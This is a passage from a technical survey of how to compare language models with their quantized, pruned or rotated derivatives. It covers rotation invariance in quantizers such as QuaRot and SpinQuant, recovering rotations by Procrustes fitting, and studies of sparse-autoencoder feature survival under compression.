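| Logit difference | Matching vocabulary | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same tokenizer | Yes, with the same tokenizer |
| CKA, stitching map, crosscoder | Paired text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
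| Comparison of generated text | Prompts alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries for quantized models assume that the quantizer did not rotate the network's axes. If it did, the first three rows apply only after someone reverses the rotation, which is easy only with a record of it.

The entries for pruned models depend on what the engineer deleted. Removing whole blocks keeps the residual stream's width but changes which layers correspond. A record of the deleted blocks is enough to match the layers again at first, but further training can weaken the match by shifting the missing blocks' functions to the remaining ones. Narrowing the residual stream makes every method in the first three rows fail, although an engineer with a record of the deletions can still subtract one model from the other at the remaining positions.

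For same-shape students, the subtraction runs without an error even when the result is meaningless. If the documentation doesn't name the starting checkpoint, the cosine similarity that Wang used on the Qwen family is a quick check. Large weight matrices from unrelated training runs would almost never score near 1 by chance, so a high value is good evidence of shared ancestry. A low value is inconclusive, as it was for Qwen's mathematics and coding models.

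## Why identical behaviour can come with different coordinates

Low cosine similarity between two models' weights does not show that the models behave differently. Rotation is the clearest example. Anyone with the model file can rotate the weights so that most of them look unrelated to the originals while every output stays the same. Engineers regularly do this to make a model easier to quantize. Plain rounding therefore keeps the base model's coordinates, but a growing number of quantizers change them by rotating the weights.

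### Rotating the residual stream

An orthogonal matrix $R$ is a square matrix that satisfies $R^{\top}R = I$. Multiplying vectors by it rotates or reflects them and preserves all lengths and angles. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can replace every residual-stream vector $h$ in a transformer with $Rh$ without changing the output, provided that the weights change to match. The proof follows one vector through the network:

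1. The embedding table supplies a starting vector for each token. Multiply every vector in the table by $R$, and the stream starts as $Rh_0$ instead of $h_0$.
2. Each attention module and MLP first normalizes the stream. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent open models, divides a vector by its root mean square, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,h/\lVert h\rVert$ for a stream of width $d$. Rotation leaves the length unchanged, which gives $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Rh) = R\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$.
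3. A matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream becomes $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$. If $n$ is the original normalized vector, the new output is $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}Rn = W_{\text{in}}n$, exactly as before.
4. A matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the stream becomes $RW_{\text{out}}$, and any output bias is multiplied by $R$ too. The module now adds $Ru$ where it used to add $u$. The stream becomes $Rh + Ru = R(h+u)$, and the next module starts from the same situation.
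5. The output head also reads from the stream, so it becomes $W_{\text{head}}R^{\top}$ and produces the original logits.

*DFRot* (Xiang and Zhang, 2024) gives the same argument for Llama and points out that the hidden values inside the attention modules and MLPs don't change. Only the residual stream moves to new axes. The MLP neurons keep their positions, so a researcher can still compare them one by one with the base model's.

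For example, in two dimensions, the activation $(3,1)$ and the reading vector $(1,2)$ give the output $3\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2 = 5$. This omits normalization, which divides by the same number in both models. A 90-degree rotation turns $(a,b)$ into $(-b,a)$, so the activation becomes $(-1,3)$ and the reading vector becomes $(-2,1)$. The output is still $(-1)(-2) + 3\cdot 1 = 5$.

Subtracting the two activations gives $(-4,2)$, which has length 4.47. This is longer than the original activation, which has length 3.16, although the model's function has not changed. The cosine similarity between the two activations is 0. Randomly rotating a real model has much the same effect. At a width of 4,096, the cosine similarity between a vector and its rotated copy is usually within about 0.03 of zero.

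Every method that needs matching axes would show a drastic change here, while the logit difference would be zero and CKA exactly 1.

### Gains and mean subtraction

The derivation used a simplified RMSNorm, without the learned gain by which a real one multiplies each position. Rotation mixes the positions, so the gains would scale the wrong quantities. With gains of 2 and 1, the original activation $(3,1)$ becomes $(6,1)$, and its dot product with the reading vector is 8. The rotated activation $(-1,3)$ becomes $(-2,3)$, and its dot product with the rotated reading vector is 7.

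Folding the gains into the reading weights before rotating fixes this. The reading vector $(1,2)$ becomes $(2,2)$, and all gains become 1. Rotation then turns $(2,2)$ into $(-2,2)$, which gives the correct value of 8 on the rotated activation.

If the gains in a derivative's model file all equal 1 and the base model's do not, somebody has probably folded them, and a rotation is a likely reason. Without this pattern, the models may still have different coordinates, because reordering the axes or flipping their signs doesn't require folding when each gain can move with its axis.

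Some older models, such as Meta's OPT, use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of a vector's entries. Subtracting the averages, 2 and 1, turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ into $(-2,2)$. The second result is twice as long as the first, so they can't be rotations of each other.

SliceGPT moves LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the weights. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the matrix $M = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so SliceGPT multiplies $M$ into the embedding table and every matrix that writes to the residual stream. It also folds the gains into the matrices that read from the stream, which leaves RMSNorm. The converted stream has no mean component even before rotation, so a fair comparison requires subtracting the mean from each of the base model's activations too.

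### Quantizers that rotate before rounding

A few positions in a language model's residual stream hold much larger values than the rest. When a quantizer rounds activations as well as weights, these outliers force a wide grid spacing on the whole vector. For example, a 4-bit grid with seven steps on each side of zero needs a spacing of 1 to cover the vector $(7, 0.4)$, which then rounds to $(7,0)$ with an error of 0.4. Rotating the vector clockwise by 45 degrees gives about $(5.23, -4.67)$. Its largest entry is smaller, so the spacing falls to 0.75, and the rounding error falls to 0.18.

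In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on Llama-2 7B using kurtosis, a statistic that is about 3 for a bell curve and grows with the number and size of outliers. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers of the original model and fell to about 3 after a random rotation.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) folds the gains, rotates the stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix, and then rounds the weights. In its basic form, every entry of this matrix is $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. In a stream 4,096 wide, each new position is therefore a sum of all 4,096 old ones, each multiplied by plus or minus 1/64, so no position keeps a recognizable part of its old role.

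QuaRot also rotates the values inside each attention head and adds further rotations that run during inference. One of these comes after the MLP's activation function, so neuron activations recorded before it still match the base model's. With weights, activations and cached attention keys and values at 4 bits, Llama-2 70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47 points, and the model kept 99% of its zero-shot performance.

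SpinQuant learns its rotations instead of drawing them at random, adjusting them on 800 text samples while the original weights stay frozen. It uses one rotation for the entire residual stream and others for the attention values in each layer. In its simpler version, all these rotations merge into the weights. The resulting model has the same architecture and tensor shapes as one made by plain rounding, so it is not obvious that the weights were rotated.

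Rotations that leave a model's function unchanged can still affect its accuracy after quantization. Liu and colleagues applied 100 such rotations, chosen at random, to Llama-2 7B and quantized each version to 4-bit weights and activations. The quantized versions' average accuracy on reasoning tasks differed by up to 13 points.

Some of this sensitivity seems to come from very few tokens. On Llama-3 8B, Xiang and Zhang measured a perplexity of 10.54 with a random orthogonal matrix and 8.20 with a randomized Hadamard matrix. When they kept the rare tokens with extremely large activations, often fewer than one in a thousand, at 16 bits, the perplexities fell to 7.83 and 7.82. Two rotated builds of one model can therefore differ in behaviour as well as axes, and a diff has to remove the difference in axes to reveal the rest.

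Later methods need less compute to calibrate rotations and use a wider variety of them. *DartQuant* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calibrated a rotation for a 70-billion-parameter model in about three hours on a single consumer graphics card. *LIRQuant* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole residual stream in one learned rotated basis and uses separate reorderings and rotations inside the blocks. Xu, Li and colleagues tested it on Llama, Mistral, Qwen3 and Mixtral models.

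Kim, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSpinQuant*, use different rotations in different layers, and even within a layer the attention module and the MLP read from differently rotated streams. The axes then change along the network. Since the stream also runs past each module unchanged, it needs an extra matrix to translate from the old axes to the new ones:

$$T = R_{\text{out}}R_{\text{in}}^{\top}.$$

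The learned rotations all stay close to the Hadamard matrix they started from, so $T$ is close to the identity. A low-rank correction can therefore approximate it, which avoids a slow multiplication by a full matrix at every module. This suggests that undoing one shared rotation before a diff would remove much of the mismatch. The remainder would still vary from layer to layer, and someone who didn't know about it could mistake it for a real change.

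You can't tell from the label "4-bit" whether a model shares coordinates with its base model. Plain rounding and GPTQ preserve the base model's coordinates when applied to the original weights. But QuaRot and SpinQuant rotate the weights before applying GPTQ, so a model whose documentation mentions GPTQ may still have rotated weights.

### Undoing a rotation

If the developers published $R$, one can undo the rotation by replacing the derivative's activation $h'$ with $R^{\top}h'$. If quantization changed the rotated activation in the earlier example from $(-1,3)$ to $(-1.1, 2.9)$, subtracting the base activation $(3,1)$ directly would give a difference of length 4.52. Rotating back first gives $(2.9, 1.1)$ and a difference of length 0.14, which is the actual size of quantization's effect. A frozen SAE's encoder must also receive $R^{\top}h'$ instead of $h'$.

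For weights, one multiplies each reading matrix by $R$ on the right and each writing matrix by $R^{\top}$ on the left. The base model's gains must also be folded in, or they will appear in the difference. Alternatively, one can fold and rotate the base model and compare the two models in the rotated basis. The difference has the same overall size either way, but rounding acted on individual entries of the rotated matrices, so only the comparison in the rotated basis shows which entries it changed most.

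A model no longer needs a separate copy of $R$ once the rotation is part of its weights, so the released file may not include one. In that case, one can estimate it from paired activations. Put the base model's activations in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the derivative's activations on the same tokens in the rows of $Y$, then look for the orthogonal matrix that brings them closest together:

$$\hat R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert XR^{\top} - Y\rVert_F^2.$$

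This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If $C = Y^{\top}X$ has the singular value decomposition $C = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the solution is $\hat R = UV^{\top}$. Dropping $\Sigma$ removes the stretching and keeps only the rotation.

*ConQuR* (Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri, 2026) uses this formula to choose a rotation that suits quantization, and DFRot uses Procrustes steps for the same purpose. The same mathematics can recover a rotation that someone else applied. This should be easier because the derivative's activations are fixed targets, whereas *ConQuR* has to update its targets each time the rotation changes.

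Suppose two tokens have activations $(3,1)$ and $(0,2)$ in the base model, and $(-1.1, 2.9)$ and $(-2,0)$ in the derivative. The formula gives a rotation of 91.7 degrees rather than the true 90 because of rounding error in the first token's activations. More tokens would usually bring the estimate closer.

A real model needs far more text. A rotation in 3,584 dimensions has about 6.4 million free parameters, and determining them takes roughly as many independent activation vectors as there are dimensions. Directions in which the activations hardly vary are the hardest to estimate. Tokens with extremely large activations can also distort the fit because they dominate the squared error. Thrash and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before fitting, and doing the same would probably help here.

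$R$ can be estimated from the embedding tables without running any text, because each vector in the quantized model's table is the base model's corresponding vector multiplied by $R$. If the tables match without any rotation, the quantizer presumably left the residual stream's axes unchanged, at least at the start of the network. With a method like ReSpinQuant, the embedding tables give only the first of many rotations.

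A Procrustes fit returns an orthogonal matrix for any two models of equal width, related or not, so the result means little unless the error on new text is small. If fine-tuning turned some directions slightly, the estimated rotation will also include part of that turn, and the diff will understate the change. QuaRot, SpinQuant and LIRQuant use one rotation for the whole stream, so one can check the fit by estimating $R$ from the embedding table and applying it at every layer. A layer that fits much worse than the rest has probably changed for some other reason.

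### What survives pruning and block replacement

Some other compression methods break the correspondence only in part. The table shows what survives and which subtraction makes sense before any retraining.

| Change to the base model | What survives | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| Delete positions from the stream (width pruning) | A list $S$ of kept positions | $h'_\ell - (h_\ell)_S$ |
| Delete whole blocks (depth pruning) | All positions, and a map $m$ from new block numbers to old ones | $h'_\ell - h_{m(\ell)}$ |
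| Rotate, then delete positions (SliceGPT) | A set of kept directions for each block, the columns of $P_\ell$ | $h'_\ell - P_\ell^{\top}h_\ell$ |
| Replace modules inside the blocks | All positions and block numbers | $h'_\ell - h_\ell$ |

*Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Minitron method selects what to delete. It runs calibration text through the model and scores attention heads, MLP neurons and stream positions by the size of their activations. Narrowing the stream affects every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, so the whole network uses one list of kept positions. If that list is 1, 2 and 4, the derivative's third position corresponds to the base model's fourth. The values already differ a little at this stage, because RMSNorm now divides by the root mean square of a shorter vector.

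Retraining makes the list less reliable. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports retraining one pruned Llama model on 94 billion tokens and a pruned Mistral NeMo model on 380 billion. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) recommends matching only the teacher's logits unless the depth has shrunk significantly. With that objective, only the starting weights favour each position keeping its old role. After so much training, the list is worth testing, for example by correlating each surviving position's activations with those of its old counterpart on the same text.

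For depth pruning, *SD$^2$* (2025) describes removing a run of consecutive blocks and connecting the two sides of the gap. If an engineer deletes blocks 17 to 22 of a 28-block model, blocks 1 to 16 keep their numbers and the old block 23 becomes block 17. SD$^2$ chooses the run with the smallest angle between the stream entering it and the stream leaving it. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) measured these angles in seven models. The smallest were among the deeper blocks, but runs that included the last block had some of the largest, so that block should stay.

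Right after pruning, the two models are identical up to the point where the blocks were deleted. At the input to the next surviving block, their activations differ by exactly what the deleted blocks used to add. A diff there measures the deletion itself, and the consequences of the deletion appear in later blocks.

Deleting stream positions without retraining works badly. When Ashkboos and colleagues removed the columns with the smallest norms, perplexity rose into the thousands after just a few columns. SliceGPT therefore first rotates the stream onto its principal components, which are directions sorted by how strongly the activations extend along them, and then deletes the weakest ones. The principal components differ between blocks, so each block gets its own rotation, and the stream needs matrices to translate between rotations, like those in ReSpinQuant. With 25% slicing, Llama-2 70B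 kept 96% of its zero-shot performance, or 99% after some fine-tuning.

This procedure preserves none of the base model's individual coordinates. A researcher who has the rotations can still express the base model's activations in the kept directions and subtract the two models' activations there, but this comparison omits whatever the base model represented along the deleted directions. Without the rotations, the researcher can still estimate $P_\ell$ with the Procrustes formula, but must map the shorter vectors into the longer space and minimize $\lVert X - YP_\ell^{\top}\rVert_F^2$.

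In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) search for a more efficient replacement for each module. They can replace an attention module or an MLP with a single linear layer, or remove it. They can also reduce the number of key-value heads in an attention module, or cut an MLP's hidden size to as little as 10% of the original. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this gives 54 combinations for each of the 80 layers, and an optimizer picks one per layer. Every replacement must have the same input and output dimensions as the original, and each old layer gets exactly one new layer.

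The training also ties the replacements to the base model's axes. Each one receives the base model's own activations and learns to reproduce the original output, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(o_p, o_c)}{\mathrm{MSE}(o_p, 0)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error, $o_p$ is the original output and $o_c$ is the replacement's. This loss penalizes rotation heavily. If the correct output were $(3,1)$ and a replacement produced the rotated version $(-1,3)$, the loss would be 2, while a replacement that produced only zeros would score 1.

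Bercovich and colleagues then train the assembled model with two losses. One is the KL divergence from the base model's outputs, and the other rewards cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states at every layer. In trials of about 5 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 84.16 with both losses and 83.07 with the KL divergence alone, which gives developers a practical reason to keep the similarity loss that preserves the axes. Nvidia trained its released Nemotron-51B this way on 45 billion tokens, and the model kept 98.4% of the base model's accuracy.

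Nemotron-51B is therefore an exception to the rule that a student with a new architecture needs a stitching map. Subtracting its residual-stream activations from the base model's and applying a frozen SAE should both be meaningful. Cosine similarity ignores length, however, so the final training does not directly prevent the activations from growing or shrinking. It would be sensible to compare the two models' activation lengths before drawing conclusions from a difference.

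## Experiments on quantized and pruned models

Plain rounding and unstructured pruning leave the base model's coordinates in place, so researchers can use the base model's SAE on the compressed model without retraining it. If feature 4,312 responded to legal boilerplate before compression, it should still do so afterward, and any change in its activation is a change in a feature that already has a label. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for such changes in quantized and pruned models and found many, but it is much less clear how many of them affect behaviour.

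### A frozen SAE on rounded weights

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared two models with rounded copies of themselves. One was Pythia-70M, a small research model, and the other was Google's Gemma-2-2B, which is about 30 times larger. Both already had public SAEs for the residual stream, at layer 4 of Pythia and layer 12 of Gemma. The experiment had four steps:

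1. Round the attention and MLP weights to $b$ bits, with $b$ running from 8 down to 4. Each row of a matrix gets its own grid, with 127 steps on either side of zero at 8 bits and only 7 at 4 bits. Embeddings and normalization weights stay at full precision.
2. Run the original and the rounded model on the same text, about 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.
3. Pass both sets of activations through the same SAE.
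4. For each feature $j$, correlate its strength $x_t$ in the original model with its strength $y_t$ in the rounded model across all tokens $t$:

$$c_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}.$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}(x, y)$ is the covariance of the two strengths, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations.

Duan counted a feature as survived if $c_j$ was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. Duan excluded features that fired on fewer than one token in a thousand, which left 5,688 features for Pythia and 7,144 for Gemma.

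To interpret these thresholds, suppose rounding adds independent noise to a feature, with a variance $q$ times the feature's own. Then $c_j = 1/\sqrt{1+q}$, so a feature stops counting as survived once the noise variance reaches about 23% of the feature's variance, and counts as damaged once it exceeds three times the feature's variance. However, the score ignores scale, so $c_j$ would still be 1 if rounding halved a feature's strength on every token.

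| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

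At 6 bits and above, nearly all the features that failed the 0.9 threshold were blurred rather than lost. Comparing weights would have shown almost no change at 6 bits, where the rounded Gemma weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.9990 with the originals. Even at 4 bits, the average was 0.98. A single feature usually accounts for a small part of an activation vector, so an error that is tiny relative to the whole vector can be large relative to the feature.

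The survival percentages depend on the threshold and the layer. For 6-bit Pythia, 80.1% of features survive at a threshold of 0.80 and 44.4% at 0.95. The gap between layers is slightly larger, with 99.95% surviving at layer 2 of the same model and 62.4% at layer 4. Duan cites the second layer as evidence that the pattern is not specific to one site. Survival does fall at both layers as precision decreases, but the size of the drop depends on the layer. Rounding errors that build up as the stream passes through successive blocks may explain part of the gap, and the two layers also have different SAEs. The 51.3% for Gemma is best understood as a result about one SAE at one layer.

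These experiments all used simulated round-to-nearest quantization. GPTQ and AWQ might preserve more features at the same bit width. Some quantizers rotate the weights, and researchers would have to undo that rotation before applying a method that requires shared coordinates.

### Does perplexity miss damage?

The paper's title is based on the 7-bit result for Gemma, where perplexity improved while almost a fifth of the active features degraded. Perplexity fell by 6.3% to 6.7% in all five random samples of text that Duan tried, and the errors in the 7-bit weights were between those at 8 and 6 bits, so the improvement doesn't look like a bug in the rounding. At 6 bits, perplexity rose by 4.0% when the text came in separate blocks of 256 tokens but fell by 3.5% with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens.

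There are two reasons to be cautious about this improvement. It occurred only in Gemma, while Pythia's perplexity got worse at every step. The intact Gemma model also scored badly, with a perplexity of 459 on the short blocks and 46 with the sliding window. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) measured 17.7 for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on text from the same source, although different tokenizers make these figures only roughly comparable. A model that predicts a text this poorly may improve by accident when its weights are perturbed.

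A more basic objection is that the blurred features may contribute little to predicting the next token, in which case perplexity missed nothing important. Duan did not test how much they contribute, and calling the change "damage" assumes that they matter.

Blurring could plausibly matter without affecting perplexity much. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models can still write rare words that they can no longer define. It hypothesizes that each feature remains usable by itself while combinations of features become unreliable. Suppose a definition needs ten features and each has an 81.3% chance of surviving, as in 7-bit Gemma. If they failed independently, all ten would survive only about 13% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real features don't fail independently, and *Saying, Not Knowing* leaves the analysis of internal representations to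 future work.

### Which features fail

A feature's survival was easy to predict from the original model alone. Duan fitted a logistic regression to four statistics of each feature, such as how often it fires and how strongly, to predict whether it would survive at 6 bits. Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, the regression gave the survivor the higher score 92% of the time for Pythia and 97% for Gemma. The best single predictor was a feature's peak strength. In Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak strength survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

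Duan's explanation is that rounding adds a roughly fixed amount of disturbance, which drowns out weak features first. The SAE probably adds to this, because Gemma's SAEs set a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold. If the threshold is 1, a disturbance of −0.1 switches off a feature with an input of 1.05 but only reduces an input of 10 to 9.9. Some of the measured degradation may therefore come from features near their thresholds, where a small change in the model looks like a large change in the feature.

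If weak features are vulnerable to any disturbance, pruning should harm the same ones. Duan tested this with magnitude pruning, which zeroes the smallest weights, and chose the amount of pruning so that perplexity roughly matched the 6-bit model. That took 17.5% of the weights in Pythia and about 16% in Gemma. The comparison used the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of features that failed under both methods by the number that failed under at least one:

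$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap between the features that failed under rounding and those that failed under pruning was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. Unrelated sets of the same sizes would have overlapped by about 0.24 and 0.37, respectively. Gemma's overlap is close to the maximum possible, because pruning affected 61% of its features and rounding affected 49%, and sets of different sizes can't overlap completely. Nearly every Gemma feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

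This strong result somewhat limits what such a diff can reveal, because a list of degraded features mostly consists of features that were weak to begin with. Someone auditing a compressed model would probably learn more from the features that degraded much more than expected from their original strength.

### Retraining the SAE on a pruned model

A frozen SAE can't find a feature that the compressed model has and the original lacks. Training a new SAE on the compressed model avoids this limitation, but the researcher then has two dictionaries and must decide which features correspond.

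Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with magnitude pruning and, separately, with Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input. They then trained SAEs on the middle-layer activations of the intact and pruned models. They counted a feature from the intact model's SAE and one from the pruned model's SAE as matched if their directions were each other's nearest neighbours and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Like stage-wise diffing, this comparison relies on shared axes.

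| Model | Weights removed | Matched features, magnitude | Matched features, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | 1.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% |

Taken at face value, the table shows that most features survive light pruning and that Wanda preserves more of them. Borobia and colleagues conclude that Wanda protects both a model's performance and its features, but their perplexity figures for Gemma 3 don't fit the claim about performance. With 30% of the weights removed, the Wanda-pruned model had more matched features but made worse predictions, with a perplexity of 822 compared with 333 under magnitude pruning.

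### The problem of the shared seed

The random seed determines the directions from which SAE training starts, and two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds learn many different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports between 44% and 68% for ten models, using a looser matching rule that lets several features share a partner.

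Borobia and colleagues also measured this and found far lower rates. Across all their conditions, SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of features. Their rates for intact and pruned models are 18 to 29 times higher, which they take as confirmation that the comparison measures real effects of pruning.

If two SAEs trained on one model agree on about 3% of their features, there is no obvious reason for SAEs trained on two different models to agree on 50% to 80%, unless they shared something the first pair didn't. They probably shared a seed. Borobia and colleagues write that they used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons between conditions. They don't state outright that both SAEs in each pair started from seed 0, but this is the natural reading, and it would explain the higher agreement.

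Removing half of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda raised its perplexity from 64.2 to 34,020, yet 30.6% of the intact model's features still had a match in the pruned model. That is about eleven times the match rate between two SAEs trained on the intact model with different seeds. A nearly useless model can hardly resemble the original more than the original resembles itself, so most of the agreement must come from the way the SAEs were trained.

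Using one seed throughout is a sensible way to keep the starting point constant, and the steady fall in match rate from 84% to 17% under Wanda shows that heavier pruning moves the activations further. But the match rates don't measure the share of the model's features that survived. A useful control would compare the intact model's SAE with a pruned model's SAE trained from another seed. If that match rate were also around 3%, it would confirm that the shared seed accounts for nearly all of the agreement.

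The same problem affects what Borobia and colleagues call their most striking finding, that rare features survive pruning far better than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 with 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, against 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many other features share. Initialization could also explain the result. SAE training adjusts a feature's direction mainly on tokens where the feature fires, so a rare feature may stay close to its random starting direction. Two SAEs with the same seed start with identical directions, so their rare features would then match regardless of how pruning changed the model. Comparing each trained direction with its starting direction would test this.

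Duan also found that features that fire more often were more likely to fail under both rounding and pruning. That experiment used a single frozen SAE, so a shared seed can't be the cause. Some of the pattern is therefore probably real, but the fivefold gap in Gemma 3 may be exaggerated.

Seed instability is a particular problem for researchers who start with the most important features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This happened because a single direction carries most of the variance in GPT-2's activations, and each SAE rebuilds that direction from a different group of features. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred. In a model with GPT-2's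 problem, a researcher who retrained the SAE after compression and looked for important features that had vanished would find dozens, even if compression had changed nothing.

### Reconstruction by official SAEs

Borobia and colleagues also applied Google's official SAEs for the two Gemma models to the pruned versions without retraining the SAEs, which removes the seed problem. The table gives the FVU and, in the last column, their perplexity figures for the same models.

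| Model | Pruning | FVU | Active features per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 20% | 0.015 | 10.2 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
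| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |

They conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing SAEs, at least at moderate sparsity. This is fair as a claim about reconstruction, because the fraction of variance the SAEs left unexplained on Gemma 3 rose only from 0.011 to 0.024 when Wanda removed half of the model's weights.

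But the FVU is a poor measure of whether the model still works. Gemma 3 had an FVU of 0.024 whether it was pruned 30% by magnitude or 50% with Wanda, yet its perplexity was about a hundred times higher with Wanda. This is partly because the FVU measures how well the dictionary reconstructs the pruned model's activations, without comparing them to the original model's. If pruning swapped the activations of two tokens, the FVU would stay the same, but Duan's correlation would fall because it pairs the two models' activations token by token.

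The measurement also comes from layer 12, so it can't reflect problems that arise later in the network. Later layers may well have had problems, since two of the runs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 failed because activations exceeded the range of 16-bit numbers. If the same numerical problem inflated some of the perplexities, the pruned model may be less damaged than the table suggests. Even so, the FVU at layer 12 didn't indicate any damage.

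A third weakness comes from the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan describe. If one direction carries a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the error on everything else is approximately

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w_1}.$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's SAEs for the Gemma 3 family, the typical correction was a factor of about 2.1. Applying that factor to the Wanda-pruned model would raise 0.024 to about 0.05. This is still low, so the dominant direction alone doesn't explain why the value is so low for a model with a perplexity of 34,020. However, the factor comes from unpruned models, and pruning could change it.

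### An earlier test on a working pruned model

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the weights of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B with Wanda. On each pruned model, they compared the original SAE, a new SAE trained on that model, and pruned copies of the original SAE.

The earlier study's pruned Gemma model still worked reasonably well, with a loss of 3.125, or a perplexity of about 23. Borobia and colleagues report a perplexity of 904 for the same model pruned with the same method to the same sparsity, but they used different test texts and calibration data, and they call their Gemma 2 baseline anomalously high. The earlier study is therefore the better guide to how an SAE behaves on a pruned model that someone might use.

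At layer 12 of the residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, and the retrained SAE explained 88.3%. Retraining thus improved the explained variance very little, and it increased the error the SAE introduced into the model's output. When Gupte and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the KL divergence from the pruned model's normal output was 0.114 with the original SAE and 0.219 with the retrained one. One possible reason is that Google could train the original SAE for much longer. Pruning a quarter of the original SAE's weights left its explained variance at 86.7%, but this pruning is hardly necessary, since the unpruned SAE works equally well.

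Another test, RAVEL, changes an SAE's features to alter one fact about an entity and checks that other facts stay the same. On the pruned model, the original SAE scored 0.79 and the retrained one 0.63 for the birth country of Nobel laureates. For the continent of a city, the original scored 0.60 and the retrained one 0.67. The base model's features can evidently still be used to change facts in the pruned model. It is unclear how much pruning weakened them, because no score is given for the original SAE on the intact model.

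The results for the MLP output are harder to use. The loss without an SAE is listed as 5.056 in the original SAE's column and 3.125 in the others, although every column should describe the same pruned model. The original SAE's large lead in some MLP tests may therefore come from a difference in setup.

### Counting neurons in quantized models

MLP neurons also keep their positions under plain quantization, so one can compare them directly without an SAE. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) studies neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

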